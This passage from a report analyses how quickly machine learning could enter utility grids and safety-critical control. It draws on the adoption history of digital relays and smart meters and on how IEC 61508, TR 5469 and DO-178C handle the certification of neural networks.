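None of this prevents a utility from running a trained model on its own computers, and doing so is becoming easier under the existing standards. NERC has revised eleven of them to accommodate virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers. The revisions take effect on 1 July 2028, and utilities may adopt them early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). The security rules and the revenue formula therefore both push utilities towards software on site, but they affect where a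 model runs more than whether a utility uses one.

### Pressure from data centres

Demand from data centres should test how strong these barriers are, because it makes it more valuable to get more out of existing lines and plants. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the Midwest and East Coast, expects a supply crunch from 2027, mostly because of new data centres, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. In late 2024 the chief executive of Pacific Gas and Electric, a large Californian utility, said its total consumption would double within five to ten years. She thought machine learning could hold the growth in peak load to 10 percent by coordinating customers' batteries, chargers and other small resources, according to Utility Dive.

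If she is right, the utility could deliver much more electricity over roughly the same network, but it would have fewer new lines on which to earn a return. A utility that cannot build fast enough may accept that trade, since otherwise it has to keep new customers waiting.

So far, evidence that utilities are buying automation faster consists mainly of pilots and predictions. Utility Dive's 2025 article describes a demonstration in which Utilidata software, running on Nvidia chips inside smart meters, helped steady voltage swings from electric-car charging. The article's other examples mostly involve analysis. Avista, for instance, cut service calls about high bills by 27 percent within a year of adopting software that identifies what is using electricity in a home. An Nvidia manager said in the article that people would stay in the loop for now. A slide by Alex Campbell of the consultancy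 EY repeats a forecast for 2027, made in January 2025 by the research company Gartner, that 40 percent of utilities' chief information officers will put AI-driven operators in control rooms.

Regulators have mostly responded to the capacity shortage by changing the terms for connecting large customers. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for these customers. The operators' proposals cover deposits, grid studies, upgrade costs and curtailment, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). These measures can ration scarce capacity without adding new models to control rooms.

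Utilities may need other equipment before they can automate. Yingchen Zhang of Utilidata told Utility Dive that algorithms already produce useful suggestions from live data, but utilities lack the technology and communications to act on them. Utilidata is a vendor, so he has an interest in saying so. Much of what he says utilities lack is hardware, on which an investor-owned utility can earn a return.

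## How fast earlier control technologies spread

Owners of critical infrastructure have adopted new control equipment before, including digital relays, programmable controllers and smart meters. The speed of those changes gives a rough idea of how fast machine learning could spread, and their causes show what might speed it up.

### The diffusion curve

The spread of a technology often follows an S-shaped curve. A few owners buy it early, many switch at about the same time, and some hold out for years. The usual equation for the share s that has switched by time t is the logistic curve:

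s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The share reaches 50 percent at t₀, and a larger growth constant k makes the curve steeper. The share is 10 percent when k(t − t₀) equals −ln 9 and 90 percent when it equals ln 9. The rise from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes (2 ln 9)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

Smart meters, which send readings to the utility automatically, grew from about 5 percent of US electricity meters in 2008 to about 70 percent in 2022. If their share s follows a logistic curve, ln(s/(1 − s)) rises by a constant k every year. It rose from −2.94 to 0.85 over those 14 years, so k is about 0.27. At that rate, going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 16 years.

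Actual growth was less smooth. The share was already near 30 percent in 2012, when utilities were spending grants from the 2009 federal stimulus act. A curve fitted to 2008 and 2012 alone would have had a k of about 0.5 and reached 90 percent by 2018. Growth slowed once most of the grant money was gone. Forecasts based on a technology's first few years can easily be wrong by a decade.

Even so, 16 years is less time than the old meters would have taken to wear out. Kinectrics estimated that they would last 25 to 35 years. If utilities had replaced meters only at the end of that life, and had bought only smart ones, the share of smart meters would have taken 20 to 28 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Many utilities therefore probably removed meters that still worked. Grants covered part of the cost, utilities no longer had to send people to read the meters, and investor-owned companies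 could earn a return on the new ones.

### Digital relays

Digital relays took longer to spread. By 2006 they had been on sale for more than 20 years and under research for about 40 (Kirby and Schwartz, *Microprocessor-Based Protective Relays Deliver More Information and Superior Reliability*, 2006). The best record of their spread comes from the Newton-Evans surveys. In 2006, 112 utilities responded (Newton, *Highlights From The North American Study of Electric Power Utilities*). T&D World published results from about 2007 and the next set in *Mid 2009 Global Protective Relay Market Study Completed* (2009). *System-Wide Replacement Strategy for Substation Protection and Automation Systems* (Myrda and Udren, 2006) covers a single company.

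| Date | Relays counted | Digital share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | Michigan Electric Transmission Company | Under 20% | Myrda and Udren |
| 2006 | Busbar protection, US utilities | 31% | Newton |
| 2006 | Small generators, US utilities | 65% | Newton |
| About 2007 | Generators, North America | Nearly 60% | T&D World |
| About 2007 | Transmission lines, North America | Over 50% | T&D World |
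| 2009 | Generators and transmission lines, North America | Over 50% | T&D World |

These shares are hard to reconcile with EPRI's 2011 survey, in which electromechanical relays still made up 50 to 90 percent of utilities' fleets. The two surveys covered different utilities, and EPRI's figure includes every kind of relay. The Michigan company also shows that one owner can lag far behind the average.

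Surveys that count devices may make the change to digital relays look slower than it was, because one digital relay can replace several electromechanical ones. Kirby and Schwartz describe a transformer on which two digital relays replace ten electromechanical ones. If a utility had ten electromechanical relays on every transformer and converted half of its transformers this way, only one in six of its transformer relays would be digital. Digital relays would make up half the total only after it had converted 83 percent of the transformers.

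Estimating k for relays requires guessing what share were digital in the early years. If 1 percent were digital in 1986 and half were in 2008, k is 0.21 and the climb from 10 to 90 percent takes 21 years. If 5 percent were digital in 1990 and the 2008 figure is unchanged, the climb takes 27 years. In both cases the share reaches 90 percent around 2020.

By 2006, distrust of digital relays was no longer the main obstacle for most utilities. Utilities in Newton's survey expected 82 percent of their new busbar relays and 98 percent of their new motor relays to be digital, although less than a third of the busbar relays already in service were digital. Old relays stayed in service because they still worked. Digital Substation reports that ten years later, utility officials told Newton-Evans that some electromechanical relays had been running since the 1960s.

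Labour costs gave utilities a reason to switch to digital relays sooner. NERC's maintenance standard requires them to test and calibrate an electromechanical relay at least every six years, but allows 12 years between tests for a digital relay that monitors itself and raises an alarm. Accidents occasionally led to the switch too. ENR's *Modernizing Protective Relays* describes a fire that badly damaged the relay room of a 254-megawatt coal plant. The owner had to rebuild the room anyway, so it installed digital relays.

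Factories and commercial sites adopted new control technology more slowly than utilities, according to Kirby and Schwartz, whose employer sells relays to both. Nuclear plants adopted it even more slowly.

### Early objections to digital relays

Engineers had good reasons to be wary of digital relays. *Digital Protective Relays Demonstrate Superior Reliability and Improve System Performance* (Middlekauff and Genz, 2025) cites a 1989 report by a maker of electromechanical relays that 0.1 percent of them failed each year and that the rate for digital ones was significantly higher. The maker had a commercial interest in saying so, but data from Schweitzer, which employs Middlekauff and Genz, also show a higher rate for digital relays in 2006. Schweitzer's relays then averaged 300 years between failures, or 0.33 percent failing each year. By 2025 the average was 1,140 years, or 0.09 percent. The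 calculation relies on customers returning failed units and assumes that every relay serves for 20 years, so the true rates may be higher.

Defenders of digital relays replied that a failure that raises an alarm is less dangerous than a silent one. An electromechanical relay gives no sign of a fault until someone tests it or it fails to protect a power line. On average, a hidden failure lasts for half the interval between tests. If 0.1 percent of relays fail each year and each is tested every six years, the average relay is out of action without anyone knowing for 0.1% × 3, or 0.3 percent, of the time.

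Kirby and Schwartz estimate that a digital relay's self-tests catch 75 to 85 percent of failures. Suppose they catch 80 percent immediately and the rest stay hidden until a test done every 12 years, so that a hidden failure lasts six years on average. At the 2006 failure rate, the relay is out of action without anyone knowing for 0.33% × 0.2 × 6, or 0.4 percent of the time, slightly worse than the electromechanical one. At the 2025 rate, the figure is 0.1 percent. Middlekauff and Genz think utilities can detect close to 100 percent of failures by also checking the relay's inputs and outputs while it runs. But with the basic self-tests alone, the sceptics' doubts were reasonable for at least the first 20 years.

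Gurevich (2006), in *Microprocessor protection relays*, made the fullest case against these relays. Gurevich, an engineer at Israel Electric, argued that they have more ways to fail because they have hundreds or thousands of times as many parts as older relays, and that they usually last no more than 10 to 15 years. In one case he described, a relay's power supply short-circuited, and as the voltage fell over half a second to a second, the microprocessor issued uncoordinated commands that disconnected every power transformer at a large substation. He also thought the benefits were overstated. Changing a relay's settings by computer is convenient, but an engineer might do it only two or three times in 20 to 25 years.

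His estimate of service life was too low, at least for the Schweitzer relays that showed no sign of wearing out after 25 years. He was more accurate about power supplies. Kirby and Schwartz say that capacitors in the power supply usually wear out first, but that a new power supply can keep a relay working beyond 30 years.

Complexity caused the most trouble in relay settings, which counts of broken parts do not cover. These settings determine when a relay trips, and a digital relay has far more of them than an electromechanical one. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) analysed the cases that utilities reported to NERC from 2016 to 2020 in which protection tripped unnecessarily, too slowly or not at all. Digital relays accounted for 59 percent of them and electromechanical relays for 18 percent. This does not show that digital relays are worse, because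 Sticht had no count of each type in service.

Comparing causes within each type avoids that problem. In Sticht's data, wrong settings account for 37 percent of digital relay misoperations, and failures of the relay itself account for 17 percent. For electromechanical relays, the figures are 7 and 37 percent. Utilities must record the type of relay only for certain causes, including these two, so all four percentages are probably somewhat high, but the contrast between the two types is still large.

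*Improving System Protection Reliability and Security* (Turner) summarizes a 2013 NERC report that attributed a dramatic rise in misoperations largely to the difficulty of programming and testing digital relays. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, attributed 57 percent of misoperations to human error and 32 percent to failed components. NERC (2013) also found that one class of misoperation came mainly from attempts to coordinate new digital relays with old electromechanical ones. Slow replacement prolongs this problem, because an owner who replaces a fifth of the fleet every five years has to run both types together for decades.

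The history of relays partly supports the claim that people use a delay to find and correct faults. Engineers cut the rate of hardware failures by about three quarters between 2006 and 2025. But wrong settings were still the leading cause of misoperations more than 30 years after digital relays went on sale. The problem predates digital relays. A faulty relay setting started the 1965 blackout, which cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

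### Controllers, control centres and grid sensors

Programmable controllers reached factories at the end of the 1960s. General Motors wanted to replace panels of relays that electricians had to rewire whenever a production line changed. Technicians could reprogram the new controllers instead, which saved labour immediately. Distributed control systems reached process plants in the mid-1970s, but owners had reason to wait for a planned shutdown or a rebuild before installing one.

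The U.S. Census Bureau surveyed factories about 17 advanced technologies, including programmable controllers, in 1988 and again in 1993. Plants that responded to both surveys had added some of the technologies and dropped others. A smooth adoption curve for a whole industry doesn't show that individual plants dropped technologies they had once used.

Electric utilities began putting digital computers in their control centres in the 1960s, and the 1965 blackout gave them a strong reason to improve what operators could see. A utility had one or a few control centres, so it could switch in a single project, without replacing thousands of devices across its territory. The computers also brought new faults. Before the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people, the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without the operators knowing.

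After blackouts, rules changed much more slowly than equipment. After the 1965 blackout, utilities set up the body that became NERC, but its standards were voluntary. NERC's board called for mandatory compliance in 1992, and two expert panels recommended it after 1997. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005, after the second great blackout, and the first 83 enforceable standards took effect in 2007, as Sticht recounts. Regulation of machine learning on the grid could likewise take years to follow an accident.

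The 2003 blackout also strengthened the case for phasor measurement units. These sensors measure voltage and current at precisely matched times across a wide area, so operators can see a disturbance spreading. Yet in 2004, nearly two thirds of the utilities Newton-Evans surveyed had no plans for wide-area measurement systems, a category that included these sensors and some automatic protection schemes. In 2006, 59 percent neither used such systems nor planned to, and another 24 percent were unsure.

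Funding made more difference to the spread of grid sensors. The 2009 stimulus act helped pay for them as well as for smart meters, and the number of networked sensors in North America rose from about 200 to more than 1,000 by the mid-2010s. The sensors were additions to the grid, so utilities could install them without waiting for older equipment to wear out. Hurst reports in *Global study finds continuing moderate growth in protective relay market* that their use was still growing in 2016.

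### What the record predicts for machine learning

Machine learning that requires a new relay or controller will probably spread at about the pace of digital relays, taking 20 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. Judging by smart meters, subsidies and a large saving in labour could shorten this to about 15 years. These estimates exclude the time a technology takes to reach 10 percent.

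Software that runs on existing computers doesn't have to wait for equipment to be replaced. The closest precedent is model predictive control, in which a program uses a mathematical model of a plant to choose setpoints for existing controllers. Software could spread much faster than new equipment. Adoption takes 15 years to rise from 5 percent to 50 percent at a growth rate (k) of 0.2, which is close to the estimate for relays, but six years at 0.5, the rate for smart meters during the years of heavy federal spending.

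Owners still need a reason to install the software. In 2006, Newton asked utilities about IEC 61850, an international standard for communication between substation devices. Of the 110 that answered, 86 were unlikely to adopt it. Some preferred the protocols they already had, and 24 saw little advantage in changing. Digital Substation reports that in 2016, more than 80 percent of North American utilities still had no plans to use it. A utility may need new network equipment as well as software to get the full benefit, but most respondents did not complain about old hardware.

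Conditions can also become less favourable. In Newton's surveys, the share of utilities that managed their operational networks separately from their office networks rose from 55 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2019. A model that runs on office servers or in the cloud needs data to cross that boundary. The two surveys may have reached different utilities, but the results don't suggest that owners were becoming more willing to connect their networks.

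All these comparisons have a selection bias. Digital relays, programmable controllers, control-centre computers, smart meters and grid sensors were included because they succeeded. Technologies that a few owners tried and abandoned rarely have a published adoption history. Solid-state relays, the generation between electromechanical and digital ones, came closer to failure. They depended completely on a separate power supply and were more sensitive to interference and extreme temperatures, according to PAC World, and digital relays overtook them.

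The relay record covers a technology that owners adopted, so it is better evidence of how long machine learning would take to spread through new hardware if owners wanted it than of whether they will want it. Suppose owners try ten new control technologies, four reach 90 percent of the market in 25 years and the other six disappear. Someone who studies only the four survivors will expect the next technology to reach 90 percent in 25 years, but the average across all ten is 36 percent.

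## How IEC 61508 certifies safety functions and treats machine learning

Shutdown systems in process plants also moved from relays to software. When plant owners began considering programmable controllers for this work in the 1980s, many safety engineers objected. Software was harder to understand and check than hardwired logic, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and people could change it too easily. In the textbook chapter *Functional Safety* (Norwegian University of Science and Technology, 2026), Lundteigen adds that the industry had no accepted way to develop software for such a critical job.

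In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, a standard for showing that an electrical, electronic or programmable system will perform a safety function reliably enough for the risk involved. Machine learning now faces much the same objections that programmable systems once did, and the standard's third edition, due in early 2027, will probably allow some machine learning.

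### One shutdown, from hazard to certificate

Lundteigen's main example is a tank that separates gas from liquid. An ordinary controller manages the pressure with an outlet valve. In a hazard workshop, engineers go through the plant section by section and combine each process quantity with a guide word, such as "pressure" with "more". For the tank, they find that the outlet valve could close by mistake, causing the pressure to rise until the tank failed and exploded.

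They then work out how much protection the tank needs. Suppose the valve closes by mistake once a year and the owner will accept one tank failure in 1,000 years. The protection has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten provides a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 100 for an electronic shutdown that closes the inlet. The shutdown may therefore fail in at most one emergency in 100.

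IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is a probability of failure on demand for a function that the plant needs less than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures for one that it needs more often or continuously.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
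| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown's target lies exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen picks the stricter level.

A real tank can fail for several reasons, so engineers add up the frequencies of each. In a fuller version of the example, the owner accepts one failure in 10,000 years, but the planned protection allows one in 833. Lundteigen adds a second electronic shutdown, which releases the gas to a flare and is allowed to fail one time in 20. Multiplying the tank's failure frequency by that probability lowers it to one in 16,667 years, and the new shutdown needs only SIL 1. The multiplication is valid only if the layers of protection fail independently.

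The designers specify what the shutdown must do and how reliably, then choose the hardware and calculate whether it meets the target. As with relays, a hidden failure lasts on average half the interval between tests. With a yearly test, a target of 1 in 100 therefore allows one hidden dangerous failure in 50 years.

This calculation does not cover mistakes in the software, which cause the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of Part 1 of the third edition, states that the probability of such systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A manufacturer may instead claim that the function meets its target if the work has met every requirement in the standard. For software, this means writing a specification, designing and coding modules to satisfy it, testing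 the modules separately and together, and checking the result of each step. A higher SIL calls for stricter methods.

An independent assessor then examines the evidence. For a product such as a safety controller, the assessor usually works for a certification company like exida or one of the German TÜV companies. A SIL belongs to a complete function, from the sensor to the valve, so the certificate does not give the controller a SIL of its own. The plant owner or an engineering company builds that function from certified products, usually under IEC 61511, the standard's version for process plants, and tests it on site before start-up.

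The plant may then operate the shutdown for 10 to 30 years. Its staff record failures, recalculate the reliability, and test more often or replace parts if the reliability is too low. Anyone who makes a change has to return to the earliest step it affects. If the owner increases the flow into the tank so that pressure rises faster, the engineers have to revisit the hazard analysis and possibly every later step. Repeating these steps would be a heavy burden for an owner who wanted to retrain a model every month, unless the approving body had accepted the updates in advance.

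### Who has to comply

IEC's standards are recommendations, and IEC does not certify anything. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not automatically create a legal presumption that a product complies. But authorities in many industries require evidence of safety before they allow a product on the market or a plant to operate, and following this standard is a widely accepted way to provide it. US rules for plants that handle hazardous chemicals, for instance, require equipment to follow generally accepted good engineering practice. A customer can also write the standard into a contract. According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), courts treat IEC documents as a guide to what the profession considers proper, even when they contain only advice.

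The constraint is therefore strong in a refinery but may be absent in a small waterworks. For example, the template for the Brisbane booster station assigns no SIL to the high-pressure stop.

The draft standard also excludes a single system that can make the risk tolerable by itself with less reliability than SIL 1 requires. In the tank calculation, engineers may assume that the ordinary controller makes accidents up to ten times less frequent, as long as the controller did not cause the problem. They could presumably assume the same for a learned controller without certifying it.

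### Why learned software fits badly

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from IEC and ISO (TR 5469), lists difficulties in verifying machine learning. The first is the lack of a specification written in advance.

A conventional shutdown system might be required to "close the inlet valve within two seconds if two of the three sensors read above 20 bar". An assessor can find the lines of code that implement this requirement and the tests at 19.9 and 20.1 bar. Suppose a manufacturer instead trains a neural network on years of sensor records to predict excess pressure and act earlier. Nobody can list every pattern of readings that should close the valve, so the training data take the place of the specification, and they may be incomplete in ways that no one has noticed.

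The assessor also cannot trace a requirement to a particular part of the network, because the network's behaviour depends on all the parameters together. Retraining the network to correct one mistake may change how it responds to other conditions, so earlier test results are weak evidence of how the retrained network will behave.

Test coverage is another problem. For ordinary code, testers measure how many lines and branches their tests have run. A simple neural network carries out the same multiplications for every input, so one test can run all its code and reveal almost nothing. Testers would instead have to cover combinations of inputs, and twenty sensors with ten possible levels each have 10²⁰ of them.

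Many of those combinations could never occur in a real tank, but the important ones are rare. If the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year, ten years of records contain about ten examples. TR 5469 warns that training can give too much weight to common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. It also warns that a model that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. A frozen model, whose parameters do not change after approval, avoids the second problem but not the first.

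Not all artificial intelligence has these difficulties. Ladkin thinks standard checks mostly work for software with explicit logical rules. Under TR 5469, a model can also count as transparent and sufficiently complete when it rests on a known scientific relationship. For example, an equation for pressure with two constants fitted to data is technically machine learning, but an assessor can check it against physics.

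### What testing alone can show

If a manufacturer cannot show that it developed a network properly, it might try to show by testing that the network rarely fails. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with rate λ would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

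e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = (ln 20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In continuous operation, SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit requires 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. If one failure occurs during that time, the requirement rises to 47 million hours. For functions that act on demand, a similar calculation gives the number of successive emergencies that the system must handle correctly.

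| SIL | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

The limit applies equally to conventional software, so IEC 61508 relies on evidence about how developers worked. That evidence is weak for machine learning, which makes the limit a problem there.

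A product that sells in large numbers could accumulate the 3,400 years of operation much sooner. The 12,761 relays that Haas and colleagues followed would together run for about 112 million hours a year if all were in service, so a frozen model in that many devices could complete 30 million hours in little more than three months. But the manufacturer would have to install the model widely before it had the evidence, and it would need to learn of every failure. The count would also restart with each new version of the model.

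One way around this is to run the model alongside a certified shutdown system, without letting the model act, and compare their decisions. This suits a function that only decides whether to close a valve. It is less informative for a model that controls continuously, because the test doesn't show how the process would respond to the model's actions.

A test rig could simulate the 300 demands for the tank's SIL 2 shutdown in days, but the simulated emergencies have to resemble real ones in everything that affects the decision. For the conventional shutdown, that means mainly the readings of three pressure sensors, but for a network with many inputs, it means the whole pattern of readings before an accident that may never have happened. Ladkin says that statistical methods could in theory be used to evaluate safety software, but that their use is controversial. IEC says the third edition will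 revise the guidance on "proven in use" equipment, but better guidance cannot reduce the number of hours needed at a given confidence.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

In its list of software architecture techniques, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People often read this entry as banning all artificial intelligence above SIL 1, but it is narrower. The techniques listed around it, such as retrying a failed operation, are ways for a running system to cope with faults. The standard's description of the AI technique mentions rules that developers might derive from the specification, so the entry was probably written with expert systems in mind.

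"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a manufacturer can still use the technique if it explains why and the assessor agrees. Under the narrow reading, the entry doesn't cover a neural network that performs the main safety function, but the manufacturer still has to provide a specification, traceable requirements and adequate tests. According to TR 5469, some other international standards explicitly forbid the use of AI.

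### Three classes of software

The third edition replaces the argument over one table entry with a classification from TR 5469. The classes depend on whether developers have methods to show that the software is safe for a particular use:

- Class I covers software that developers can build and review under the existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers software for which the existing standards are not enough, but for which developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties.
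- Class III covers software for which no such set of methods is known.

The pressure equation with two fitted constants would probably be class I. A neural network could be class II or class III, depending on the application. For software that cannot comply with the existing standards directly, TR 5469 suggests dividing the work into three stages (acquiring data, producing the model and running it) and setting acceptance criteria for each.

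IEC's national committees voted on the draft of Part 1 between February and May 2025. The draft applied the standard to class I software, and to class II software together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It left out class III, so manufacturers could not claim conformity for such software. A note allowed SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class. A vendor could therefore sell a certified computer that runs a class III network, and a careless buyer might think the certificate covered the network too.

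The draft of Part 3, which covers software, was less clear. It named all three classes in its scope but required nothing extra for classes II and III, at least in the version published in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The wording looks half-edited, so some words may be missing.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC's (2026) summary of Part 1, the scope clarifies the position of artificial intelligence by software technology class. The summary does not list the classes the standard covers, so the final rule may differ from the draft. It does limit the related requirements to hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. The third edition will therefore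 decide which software qualifies, but most of the detailed rules for machine learning will have to come from TS 22440.

At least part of that document is also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the document's first part as requirements for using AI within safety functions, for protecting AI-controlled systems by conventional means, and for using AI to develop safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. If IEC 61508 refers to requirements that are not ready, class II software will be permitted in principle, but there will be no agreed way to use it.

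IEC 61511, the standard that process plants use, could cause a further delay. IEC's collection *Functional safety* (2026) still contains the 2016 version of that standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment. But plants already build their safety functions from products certified under IEC 61508, so they could probably install a certified device with a learned component before IEC revises IEC 61511.

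IEC took 12 years to produce the second edition and will have taken about 17 to produce the third. Networks can enter the protection layer faster through reclassification than through changes to the text. If researchers find a convincing way to verify a network that is now class III, it becomes class II without another vote on IEC 61508. Assessors will then have to judge whether the new method is good enough, and manufacturers, who usually pay them, will want them to approve it.

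### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469's description of AI leaves out adaptive control, one of the earliest safety-related uses of AI. In that description, a model holds knowledge and an algorithm queries it, for example to make a prediction. The algorithm is ordinary software, so engineers can often check it under the existing standard.

Ladkin's counterexample is an F-15 fighter that NASA modified in the early 2000s. A neural network adjusted the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces so that the pilot could keep control after damage. The network itself issued commands, and a wrong one could have caused harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report's account does not apply to such a controller, and that standards still do not deal adequately with adaptive control.

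The first step of this argument is weaker than the conclusion. The report mentions predictions only as an example of an output, as Ladkin acknowledges. A defender could also call the network's parameters the model and the code that multiplies them the algorithm, and the F-15 would then fit the report's description. That reply works well if the parameters are fixed. If the network keeps adapting in flight, its parameters are no longer the ones an assessor examined, and relabelling the components does not solve this. BSI says that TS 22440 will apply to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, so its treatment of adaptive systems will be a fair test of Ladkin's complaint.

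### Railways and machinery

Europe's railway software standard, EN 50128, was stricter than IEC 61508: its 2011 edition marked artificial intelligence for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 1 upwards. EN 50716, which covers software on trains as well as in signalling, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. Even a more permissive entry would do little for machine learning in signalling, because many signalling functions need SIL 4, and demonstrating that level by testing alone would take at least 300 million failure-free hours. Lundteigen explains that these functions need SIL 4 because railways have few other systems that could help reduce risk.

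The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers pumps and compressors as well as factory robots. Manufacturers can declare for themselves that most machines comply, but an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Unlike IEC 61508, the regulation is binding law, and manufacturers cannot avoid that assessment by choosing a different technical standard.

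The regulation does not ban such components, so machine learning has a legal route into safety functions. The term "self-evolving" could also leave a gap, because a manufacturer might argue that a frozen model does not evolve and so does not need the outside assessment. Yet a frozen network can be just as hard to specify and test as one that keeps learning.

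## How aviation approves software and what machine learning changes

A waterworks can install an uncertified controller if its own engineers agree, but an airliner cannot carry passengers until a government agency has approved its design. That agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Both accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. Manufacturers may propose another method but rarely do.

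DO-178C suits code that people write line by line, and neither agency has finished adapting its approach to neural networks. As a result, DO-178C slows the use of machine learning in aircraft more than any other rule described so far. But Boeing's 737 MAX shows that checks can weaken even when the formal process stays the same.

### From severity to software level

Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed or acted when it should not. They put the result in one of five severity classes, and the class sets the software level. A higher level has more objectives, such as showing that tests cover every requirement. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must be independent of the person who did it.

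| Worst effect on an airliner | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided that rate equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

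It also applies to parts that break, not to programming mistakes. For software, DO-178C, like IEC 61508, requires evidence of careful development, because a test would need about three billion hours without a failure. Level A means the developer took every precaution the standard requires for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

At Level A, the developer breaks each system requirement into software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Every requirement must lead to code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. The developer writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code the tests run, which is called structural coverage. Level C requires the tests to run every statement, and Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds a requirement for evidence that each condition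 within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the panels that reduce lift after landing, if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
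| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the arming, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. Structural coverage is a way to find behaviour that no requirement calls for, because if the requirement-based tests never reach a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing or the code has no purpose.

### Where a neural network breaks the method

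Collision avoidance is a good example because engineers have built the same function with and without a neural network. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. Engineers designed the logic of the older version, TCAS, around particular scenarios. Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables that a computer calculates in advance. Engineers supply a probabilistic model of how the aircraft might move, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller penalties for alerts. The computer calculates the expected penalty for each possible instruction in each situation, and in flight the system picks the instruction with the lowest.

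These tables are closer to conventional optimization than to machine learning, because they come from the engineers' model rather than from examples. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* nevertheless describes them as risk models developed through machine learning.

ACAS Xu is the version for drones. It can turn the aircraft without a person's approval, which makes it closed-loop control. The tables in an early prototype took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft computer. In 2016, Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford showed that neural networks could imitate the tables in about a thousandth of the space. The best-known version has 45 networks, each for a different combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach similar altitudes. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two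 aircraft, and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Each has six hidden layers of 50 units, with 13,305 parameters in total. Together, the 45 networks have about 600,000 parameters, which fit in 2.4 megabytes.

If a manufacturer wanted to certify these networks under DO-178C, the hazard assessment would work as usual, since a wrong turn is equally dangerous whether it comes from a table or a network. The high-level requirements would also be clear because these networks, unlike most, have a reference table that gives the correct scores for every situation it lists.

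The method fails at the network's low-level requirements, which are its parameters. Engineers can explain any entry in the table by repeating the calculation, but according to the FAA, the network's designer can neither derive the parameters from the higher-level requirements nor show that they cover those requirements.

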